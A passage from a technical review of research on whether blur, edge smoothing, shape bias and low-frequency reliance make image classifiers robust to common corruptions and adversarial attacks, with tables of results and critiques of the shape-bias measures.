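The balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on images with high levels of noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with damage such as pixelation. Most of the gain again came from the contrast step. Blur alone helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather. The weather tests covered rain, drizzle, snow and icy windows, but not fog, where low-pass filtering does worst.

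Accuracy rose from 17% to 40% under FGSM and from 11% to 39% under PGD, but the largest max-norm budget was only 0.001, the same quarter of an 8-bit level that Jang and Tong used. The balanced network already misclassified most images at that budget, so it would probably have almost no accuracy left at 8/255. Lu and colleagues also test what they call black-box attacks, but these add random noise without searching for a perturbation that causes errors, so they belong with the tests on damaged images.

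They also compared their schedule with adversarial training at budgets of up to 4/255. The adversarially trained networks resisted the gradient attacks but did worse on random noise and took 4.6 times as long to train. The schedule is therefore a quicker way to make networks resistant to common corruptions, but there is no evidence that it could replace adversarial training against a real attacker.

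### Edge-preserving smoothing

Filters that keep edges sharp might seem better than blurring for teaching classifiers to use shape. The experiments on this use filters related to the bilateral filter.

Iwata and Okuda (2023), in *CNN Pretrained Model with Shape Bias using Image Decomposition*, smoothed all of ImageNet by two methods. The first method draws one surface through the local peaks of brightness and a second through the local troughs, then replaces the image with the average of the two. It treats any rapid oscillation as texture, so it can remove even strong texture, which a bilateral filter would keep. The other method, L0 smoothing, reduces the number of places where neighbouring pixels differ, which leaves flat patches with sharp borders. Iwata and Okuda trained ResNet-50 on ordinary and smoothed images together, then for ten more epochs on ordinary images only.

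| Training images | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Shape bias after extra training | Clean accuracy after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary and peak-trough smoothed | 26.6% | 75.4% | 26.7% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary and L0-smoothed | 26.9% | 72.2% | 27.2% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary and stylised | 37.0% | 64.6% | 36.2% | 74.1% |

The increase of five to six points in shape bias is about the same as Hermann and colleagues got from a simple blur, but it persisted after the extra training on ordinary images, with no loss of clean accuracy. Longer training may explain part of the good accuracy, since the mixed sets had twice as many images per epoch. The effect also varied by network. L0 smoothing followed by extra training raised the shape bias of ConvNeXt-T from 30.8% to 36.5%, but that of EfficientNetV2-S only from 14.4% to 15.2%.

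Iwata and Okuda then trained the ResNet-50 networks further on sketches and logos, which have little texture. Starting from the network trained on L0-smoothed images instead of the one trained on ordinary images raised accuracy from 78.8% to 81.8% on sketches and from 58.9% to 63.6% on logos. The L0-smoothed network also did better than the one trained on stylised images, which had a much higher shape bias. They left tests of robustness to noise and attacks to future work.

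Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion*, used much stronger smoothing. Edge-enhancing diffusion lets colour spread through the image like heat, but mainly along edges:

∂u/∂t = ∇ᵀ g(∇u_σ ∇u_σᵀ) ∇u, where g(s) = 1 ÷ √(1 + s ÷ κ²)

Here u is the image and u_σ is a slightly blurred copy, which the method uses to find the edges. Colour spreads along an edge at the full rate of 1 and across it at the rate g(s), where s is the square of the edge's steepness. The milder setting uses κ = 1/15. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and changes by 0.2 per pixel at an edge, s ÷ κ² is 9 and the rate across the edge is 0.32. Some colour therefore spreads across even a fairly strong edge, and weak edges can vanish over the 5,792 steps.

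In a small classification test, ResNet-34 was trained on 11 categories of objects, such as cars, people and traffic signs, cut out of street photographs. When trained on ordinary images, it was 91.3% accurate on ordinary images but only 56.5% accurate on smoothed ones. When trained on smoothed images, it was 81.6% accurate on smoothed images and 83.5% accurate on ordinary ones. The network trained on smoothed images had learned to classify objects without their texture, and restoring the texture did not lower its accuracy. However, it was about eight points less accurate on ordinary images than the network trained on ordinary images.

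Most of the experiments concern segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by the total area they cover and averaged over classes.

| Network and training images | Score on ordinary images | Score on smoothed images |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 72.6% | 19.5% |
| CNN, smoothed | 57.9% | 56.6% |
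| CNN, 80% ordinary and 20% smoothed | 70.2% | 54.5% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| Transformer, smoothed | 52.8% | 52.9% |

Training on a mixture of smoothed and original images gives most of the benefit with only a small drop in scores, much as mixed training did with blur. Training only on smoothed images lowers scores substantially, and with the stronger setting the largest losses were on small or faint objects. The score for traffic lights fell from 63% to 23%, while the score for sky fell only from 94% to 88%. The researchers traced much of the loss to object borders that the diffusion had blurred away.

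Smoothing the training photographs to suppress texture did not help the CNN in a new setting either. On images from a driving simulator, the CNN trained on smoothed street photographs scored 32.5%, compared with 48.9% for the one trained on ordinary street photographs. Objects in the simulator are more angular than real ones, so the two settings differed in shape as well as texture.

Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues also attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, apparently in 8-bit levels. They measured what share of its accuracy each network kept, which favours networks that start with lower accuracy. The network trained on smoothed images did better in all four attacks designed to produce a particular wrong label, but in only one of the four designed to produce any wrong label. They conclude that training on smoothed images does not generally improve adversarial robustness.

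They saw a clearer benefit when they perturbed images after the smoothing, as if the attacker could alter the image between the filter and the network. But they used only FGSM and didn't compute an attack through the diffusion.

### What the shape-bias score measures

Nearly all of these comparisons use the cue-conflict score, which has serious problems. Kim and colleagues point out that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture but no better at recognising shape. The Sobel filter in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues came close to this, raising shape bias by five points but the share of images labelled by shape by only one point.

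In a more extreme example, Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside a ResNet at decreasing precision, down to 2 bits, and its accuracy collapsed while its shape bias rose.

The choice of labels also distorts the score. Networks trained on ImageNet choose among 1,000 categories, but most evaluations, including Jang and Tong's, consider only the 16 in the test. With the restricted list, convolutional networks matched the shape on 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 30%. With the full list, they matched the shape on 4% and the texture on 21%. These averages correspond to shape biases of about 40% and 16% for the same networks and images.

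Many of the cue-conflict images are also unclear. Kim and colleagues measured how well 88 participants agreed on what they saw, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For these images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes and only 0.29 on textures. Networks that did well on the shapes in these images tended to do well on line drawings of edges but not on silhouettes, so their shape score seems to reflect local outlines more than an object's overall form.

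REFINED-BIAS, a proposed replacement for the cue-conflict test, shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by how high the network ranks the right label among all its categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no preference on this test, with 49% for texture compared with 77% on cue-conflict images. Contrastive learning teaches a network to respond alike to altered copies of an image, including blurred ones. It significantly raised shape preference only on REFINED-BIAS, while adversarial training did so only on cue-conflict images.

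Kim and colleagues count this in favour of their test, because they expected adversarial training to leave shape preference unchanged. That reasoning is partly circular, since a good test should settle whether adversarial training makes networks use shape. The objections to the ratio and to the restricted labels don't depend on this reasoning.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* drops conflicting cues altogether. The team removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left. To remove texture they used a bilateral filter, with a window of 12 pixels and a range width of 170 on a scale of 255. They applied it only to test images and trained nothing on them. To disrupt shape, they cut the images into a grid of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 tiles and shuffled them. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images:

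| | Tiles shuffled, 3×3 | Tiles shuffled, 6×6 | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a vision-language transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but little more than a quarter when small tiles of the image were out of place. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and that modern training reduces this dependence. They also argue that the original experiment favoured texture, because the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that having people click on silhouette icons nudged them towards shape.

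The evidence against texture bias is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the team's measurements, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the fine texture and 80% of the edge structure. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 left 35% of the texture and 66% of the edges. Coarse textures such as stripes contribute little to these measurements. Shuffling tiles also breaks up large patterns and creates false edges, so it damages more than shape. Most of the test photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. A network may also recognise an object without its texture yet still follow the texture when shape and texture conflict, so the results of both experiments could be correct.

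A similar study, *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025), found almost the opposite. It removed texture with 16,384 steps of edge-enhancing diffusion, and removed shape by dividing each image into 32 irregular cells and filling each cell with a random piece of the same photograph. ResNet-101 classified 98.9% of the original images correctly, 84.8% of those without shape and only 32.6% of those without texture. The number of cells was close to the 36 tiles of the other study, so how much a network appears to rely on texture seems to depend heavily on how the pieces are cut and filled, and on how strongly the images are smoothed.

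Across 43 networks, the score that Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues built from these tests agreed well with cue-conflict shape bias. But networks with a higher shape bias were not always more resistant to image damage. RegNetY had a cue-conflict shape bias of 45.6% and kept 71% of its accuracy on damaged images, while a large ConvNeXt had a shape bias of 34.8% and kept 78%. Average accuracy on images without shape and images without texture predicted resistance to damage better than shape bias did, since a network that can use either cue can rely on one when damage removes the other.

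Lu and colleagues provide the best independent check on training with degraded images. They tested networks on 6,874 pictures in which the arrangement of objects in an unrelated scene forms a familiar shape, such as a guitar or a teapot, so fine texture gives no clue to the shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images did so in only 14.3%, despite the high shape bias that such training produces. The network trained on the slowest version of the infant-vision schedule recognised the shape in 36.2% of the pictures and named the surrounding scene in 20%, compared with about 60% for the other networks. Training on degraded images can therefore make a network use overall shape more, though the fastest version of the schedule reached only 16.4%. Lu and colleagues did not report this test for blur alone.

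## Whether reliance on low frequencies or shape causes robustness

Networks trained on blurred or infant-like images used shape more but gained little robustness to attacks. Robust networks do tend to rely more on lower frequencies and shape than ordinary networks do, but adversarial training could produce the robustness and these preferences separately. The comparison therefore can't establish that either preference makes a network robust. Experiments that change one preference and then attack the network provide stronger evidence.

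### Low frequencies in robust networks

The best-known case for low frequencies comes from *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), in which Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. They added a penalty that pushed the network to treat two pictures as similar if they produced similar activity in recordings from a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1). On average, the smallest perturbation that fooled the network grew from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255.

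Two measurements compared how much the ordinary and mouse-guided networks rely on low frequencies. The first was the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies. It was 0.442 cycles per pixel for the ordinary network and 0.316 for the mouse-guided one, and would be about 0.40 for random noise. The second used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture, such as a ship, with the high frequencies of another, such as a frog. The ordinary network chose the low-frequency picture's label once that picture supplied all frequencies up to about 8.4 cycles per image. The mouse-guided network did so at about 5.9, so it gave more weight to low frequencies.

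The results with monkey data fit the low-frequency explanation less well. Training a VGG-19 network to predict activity in monkey V1 raised the smallest perturbation from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but the half-power frequency fell only from 0.316 to 0.306. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. They estimate that V1 neurons preferred about 2.7 cycles per image in the mouse experiment and 16.3 in the monkey experiment.

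They then compared 17 colour CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, and found that more robust networks had lower-frequency perturbations. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a related pattern inside networks, where the units of robust models prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in monkey V1.

Two of the 17 networks had a fixed filter in front, during both training and inference. One filter was a Gaussian blur, and the other used PCA to keep 512 patterns. Li and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through the filter, ran several attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They did the same for ten ImageNet networks, including one with a blur. The averages were:

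| Networks | Clean accuracy | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six ordinary | 93.8–95.0% | 1.0–1.8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained for common corruptions | 94.8–95.8% | 1.5–3.5/255 |
| CIFAR-10, blur with σ = 1.5 | 90.7% | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 patterns | 89.9% | 2.7/255 |
| CIFAR-10, seven adversarially trained | 88.3–92.2% | 15.3–18.5/255 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.45/255 |
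| ImageNet, blur with σ = 3 | 71.9% | 2.1/255 |
| ImageNet, two adversarially trained | 57.9–62.4% | 10.5–10.8/255 |

The blur made networks harder to attack, but adversarial training did five to eight times better. The paper describes blurring as comparable to other robust methods, which may be fair for common corruptions but not for attacks.

The blurred CIFAR-10 network also counts against the idea that low-frequency reliance is the main cause of robustness. Its half-power frequency was 0.181, far below the mouse-guided network's 0.316, but a smaller perturbation fooled it (2.3/255 against 3.1/255). The comparison is rough because one network used colour images and the other greyscale. The blur itself also accounts for part of the low half-power frequency, since it weakens the high frequencies in the attacker's gradient whatever the network has learned.

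Both too little and too much blur lowered accuracy on common corruptions. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks did worse on corrupted images than the ordinary network, even though they gave more weight to low frequencies in hybrid images. Li and colleagues think this is because the adversarially trained networks had such low accuracy on clean images.

### The band of frequencies that people use

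People may not rely mainly on the lowest frequencies either. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies matter for recognition by covering them with noise. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise at one of four strengths to one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, meaning its top frequency was twice its bottom one. If a little noise in a band halves someone's accuracy, that person probably depends on that band.

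Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the photographs into 16 categories. People were sensitive to noise in a single octave, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image, or one cycle every four to eight pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The networks were sensitive to noise across 2.3 to 6 octaves, and they failed on noise at frequencies that people could ignore.

Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias. The band's width, its centre, and the network's peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias. They also accounted for 66% of the variation in robust accuracy among adversarially trained networks, but there wider bands went with more robustness. The most robust of these networks had the bands least like people's, although Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band to match people's might make it more robust.

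The 66% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from about ten versions of one ResNet-50, trained with different attack budgets. With ten data points, even three unrelated measurements would account for a third of the variation on average.

### One network design trained in 48 ways

The 76 networks differed in design as well as training, and either could affect both frequency use and robustness. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) held design constant by testing 48 ResNet-50 networks. They measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by clean accuracy, and high-frequency bias the same way with high-pass filters.

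The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant. The last two columns combine common corruptions with a set of naturally difficult photographs.

| Bias | PGD accuracy, all networks | PGD, adversarially trained | PGD, others | Corruptions, adversarially trained | Corruptions, others |
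|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 0.47 | – | – | −0.91 | – |
| Low-frequency bias | 0.73 | – | 0.53 | −0.91 | 0.48 |
| High-frequency bias | −0.40 | −0.59 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Width of the noise-sensitive band | 0.49 | 0.65 | – | −0.62 | −0.54 |

Much of the 0.73 correlation between low-frequency bias and adversarial robustness probably arises because adversarial training raises both, so it gives only limited support to the low-frequency explanation. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness first rose with low-frequency bias and then fell. Among the other networks, robustness had a correlation of 0.53 with low-frequency bias and the same correlation with high-frequency bias, so networks that handled either kind of filtered image well tended to be a little more robust.

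Shape bias predicted adversarial robustness no better, with no significant correlation within either group. The most robust networks had a shape bias of about 0.5, a balance between shape and texture. Higher shape bias also did not always accompany higher low-frequency bias. The network trained on stylised images had a higher shape bias than the ordinary network (0.81 versus 0.21) but a lower low-frequency bias (0.56 versus 0.63).

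Gavrikov and Keuper warn that their adversarially trained networks were very similar, because they were all trained with the same recipe under different attack settings. They conclude that no single bias predicts how well a network generalises, but don't rule out that a bias helps in combination with something else.

The link between adversarial training and shape depends on the test. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks classified images by shape about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary networks. Kim and colleagues found such an increase only on cue-conflict images, where it was larger than the increase from training designed to promote the use of shape. If Kim and colleagues' own test is better, adversarial training makes networks robust without making them use shape much more.

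### Changing shape bias

Training on stylised images had raised both shape bias and accuracy on damaged images, but it also made the training set much more varied. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape bias from that of variety by using edge maps, which are black-and-white outline drawings with no texture or painting styles.

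They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories. Every network except the ordinary one was trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary images. All ended with about 87% accuracy on clean images. The cue-conflict test used 100 images. The shape-bias column is calculated from the counts using the usual formula.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
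|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but didn't improve accuracy on corrupted images. Applying styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost ten points. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, although it had the lowest shape bias of the networks trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that shape bias is only a byproduct.

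The argument relies partly on counting shape answers instead of using the usual ratio. By count, the network trained on edge maps used shape more than the one trained on stylised photographs (46 answers against 34). By the ratio, the edge-map network used it less (75% against 94%), which makes the results look less contradictory. However, shuffling tiles of the image reduced the edge-map network's accuracy more, which suggests that it did depend more on layout. The comparison between the edge-map network and one trained without altered images comes out the same on either measure, and it is enough to rule out the idea that every increase in shape bias protects against corruptions.

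In another experiment, the team adjusted only the settings that rescale the ordinary network's internal signals, using images with one type of corruption. Accuracy on images with Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. The network had therefore already learned features that survive blur, but had given them little weight. The same adjustment on stylised images raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

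None of these tests involved an attacker. In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) went further and gave the classifier only edges during both training and inference. This removes most texture and colour, so the classifier cannot go back to using them.

The researchers tried several edge detectors, including a neural network and Canny, a standard method that blurs the image slightly, measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, and keeps thin lines where the change is steepest. Their own version, Robust Canny, also sets every brightness change below a threshold to zero before looking for lines. The attacker knew the whole system and used BPDA to get around steps without a usable gradient. Fashion MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothes.

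| Dataset and budget | What the classifier receives | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, 25/255 | Edges from a neural network | 90.2% | 0.2% |
| | Edges from Canny | 88.3% | 40.0% |
| | Edges from Robust Canny | 87.0% | 76.8% |
| | Whole image, adversarial training | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Edges from a neural network | 87.1% | 0.8% |
| | Edges from Robust Canny | 67.9% | 36.3% |
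| | Both kinds of edges | 79.2% | 33.1% |
| | Whole image, adversarial training | 76.5% | 44.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Both kinds of edges | 64.1% | 22.7% |
| | Whole image, fast adversarial training | 55.5% | 30.2% |

On Fashion MNIST, all three edge-based classifiers worked from outlines, yet their robust accuracy ranged from almost zero to 77%. Using shape did not protect the classifier when the attacker could change the outlines. Robust Canny probably works because of its threshold. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 16/255, which is too little to erase a strong edge or draw one on a plain background. Clothes on a black background have mostly strong edges, while photographs have many weak ones close to the threshold, and a small change can push these above or below it.

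The CIFAR-10 results may still be too high. With both kinds of edges, accuracy fell from 45.3% after 10 steps of PGD to 33.1% after 40, so a longer attack might lower it further. The adversarially trained network lost less than two points over the same range. Sun and colleagues also ran an attack that uses no gradients, and their classifiers resisted it better than an adversarially trained network did, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

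Sharp outlines consist largely of high frequencies, so Robust Canny is also evidence that a classifier can gain robustness without relying on low frequencies. On images with common corruptions, using its edges raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.7% for CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 27.4% to 22.6% for a small version of ImageNet.

### Changing frequency reliance

A network can be pushed towards low frequencies without changing its input. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, added a term to the training loss:

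loss = L(x, y) + λ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖²

Here L is the ordinary loss, f gives the network's raw scores for each category, x_low is a low-pass filtered copy of the image x, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term penalises the network for giving different scores to an image and its blurry copy, which discourages it from using fine detail.

This gave no robustness on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of about 8/255. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it gave 41%. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to where each dataset's useful information lies. Most of what identifies a digit is in the low frequencies, and even ordinary SVHN networks were not very sensitive to high ones, while in CIFAR-10 the useful information is spread over the spectrum. They also found that attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained only on low-pass images moved to low frequencies, and conclude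 that forcing a network to use low frequencies is not necessary for robustness.

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, acted on the gradient that an attacker would follow. They took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels and rewarded the network when its low-frequency components were large relative to its high-frequency ones. Along one row of the spectrum, the score is

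B = M₁^α₁ · M₂^α₂ · … · Mₗ^αₗ

where M₁ is the strength of the lowest frequency, Mₗ that of the highest, and the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. The exponents add up to zero, so the network can't raise its score by making the whole gradient larger.

On CIFAR-10 this left clean accuracy at 93.1% and slightly improved results on 14 of 19 corruptions. Among networks trained on FGSM examples, a bias towards low frequencies lowered accuracy on fog-corrupted images from 63.0% to 56.6%, while a bias towards high frequencies raised it to 67.2%. Chan and colleagues report that a low-frequency bias also improved adversarial robustness in some settings and that a high-frequency bias reduced it. These results support some causal role for frequency, though they say they aimed to study the link rather than build a competitive defence.

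### Brain-aligned networks and phase scrambling

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the low-frequency explanation. It starts from ResNet-18 networks, each trained both to classify 50 ImageNet categories and to match brain-scan responses from one of seven regions of the human visual system. Networks matched to later regions, which are important for recognising objects, were more robust than those matched to V1. Matching a network to random noise, or to responses to the wrong images, did not produce these gains.

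To see whether frequency reliance could explain this, Shao and colleagues attacked each network using PGD with a budget of 4/255 and measured the share of the successful perturbations' power in each frequency band. They correlated the change in each band's share with the gain in robustness across ten networks. Below 3.5 cycles per image the rank correlation was 0.87, so networks whose perturbations had moved towards the lowest frequencies were more robust. The correlation was −0.81 for the highest band, 56 to 112 cycles per image. But it was also −0.67 for 7 to 14 cycles, and the strongest correlation, 0.98, was for the 28 to 56 cycles that people rely on.

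These correlations are not independent evidence, because the shares of the perturbation's power must add up to 100%, so a smaller share in the highest band means a larger share elsewhere. Still, they suggested that benefits credited to low frequencies might come from the human band. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 keeps half the strength of a wave at 28 cycles per image and 6% at 56, so earlier experiments with blur had preserved some of that band.

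Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to prefer particular bands, using phase scrambling. Each wave in an image has a strength and a phase, which sets where its light and dark stripes fall. Scrambling keeps the strength and randomises the phase. If M is 1 for frequencies to keep and 0 for frequencies to scramble, φ is the original phase and φᵣ a random one, the new phase is

φ′ = angle of [M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ)]

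and values of M between 0 and 1 scramble partially. If M protects only the low frequencies in the photograph of the tabby, the coarse blob of the cat stays in place, while the stripes and hairs turn into a texture scattered over the whole picture. A blur would just make the fine detail fainter. After scrambling, it is still there at full strength but no longer helps to identify the cat, so a network that relies on it will make mistakes in training.

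The team protected four different ranges:

- only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image
- the range that a blur with σ = 1.5 would keep
- ranges matching the mixture of blur widths that Jang and Tong had used
- only the human band.

In most conditions they replaced 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. For the mixture of blur widths, the probabilities in the paper add up to about 31% and 80%. For each condition they trained five networks from different random starting weights, because a small difference between two single networks could be chance. They then ran PGD on 2,500 unaltered test images at seven budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255, and combined the results into one score, the area under the curve of accuracy against budget.

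The scrambling changed frequency reliance as intended, but the effect on robustness was small or harmful, despite the correlation of 0.98 between the two. Networks biased towards low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so, although the methods section describes all the frequency-biased networks as comparable to or worse than ordinary ones. Networks biased towards the human band were clearly less robust, especially when the bias was stronger. Training on a mixture of both kinds of image, intended to reproduce the frequency profile of the brain-matched networks, also made networks less robust than ordinary training did.

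The reverse experiment gave a little more support to the low-frequency explanation. Scrambling only the human band during training reduced robustness, but scrambling only the lowest frequencies reduced it more.

Shao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with filtered images, which is closer to the usual proposal to train on blurred pictures. None of these networks was more robust than the ordinary ones. This need not conflict with the small gains of blur-trained networks in earlier tests, which used budgets well below the smallest one here. Filtering also changed frequency reliance less cleanly than the main experiment did, and the filter that kept only the lowest frequencies mostly raised reliance on other bands.

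The brain-matched networks had shifted less towards low frequencies than the networks biased towards them, so a larger shift cannot explain their robustness. In a comparison with closely matched training, the network biased towards the lowest frequencies had about twice the shift of the brain-matched networks but was no more robust than any of them. The network trained with the mixture of blur widths had up to four times their shift but was only as robust as the one matched to brain region LO, whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed.

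The frequency-biased networks' representations of images also didn't become much more similar to the brain's. Shao and colleagues propose that robustness comes from representing different views of one object close together and different objects far apart, and that a preference for low frequencies is a side effect. Their experiments are evidence against frequency as the main cause, but don't directly test this alternative.

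### The case for a filter at inference

Altering only some of the training images may be too weak a test of the low-frequency explanation. In the 30% and 50% conditions, at least half of the images stayed sharp, so training still rewarded the use of fine detail. There was also no filter at inference to weaken perturbations. This is a good objection to the experiment with filtered images, but it applies less well to phase scrambling, which shifted frequency reliance further than brain matching did and still produced less robustness than most of the brain-matched networks had.

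A filter that stays in place at inference is a different intervention, because the network then receives only filtered images. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method may miss constraints built into the visual system, such as the receptive fields of its neurons. They also point out that a filter layer changes the gradients used in training and in attacks, which makes any gain in robustness harder to interpret. This matters less for a Gaussian blur than for BFNet, because an attacker can compute the blur's gradient exactly. The blur layer that Li and colleagues tested increased the smallest perturbation that fools the network by a factor of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

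But this gain may come from the blur weakening the perturbation, not from what the network relies on. By the earlier estimate for a noise-like gradient, the blur alone should force the attacker to use a perturbation about 5.3 times larger at σ = 1.5 and about 10.6 times larger at σ = 3. Each measured gain is less than half its estimate. The estimates are rough, but the shortfall suggests that the networks behind the blur had become more sensitive to the frequencies that still reached them, as MobileNetV1 seemed to when it trained only on low frequencies.

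Measuring the smallest successful perturbation after it passes through the filter would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training on low frequencies. If the training makes the network itself more robust, this filtered perturbation should be larger than the smallest one that fools an ordinary network. If all the robustness comes from the filter, the filtered perturbation should be the same size or smaller.
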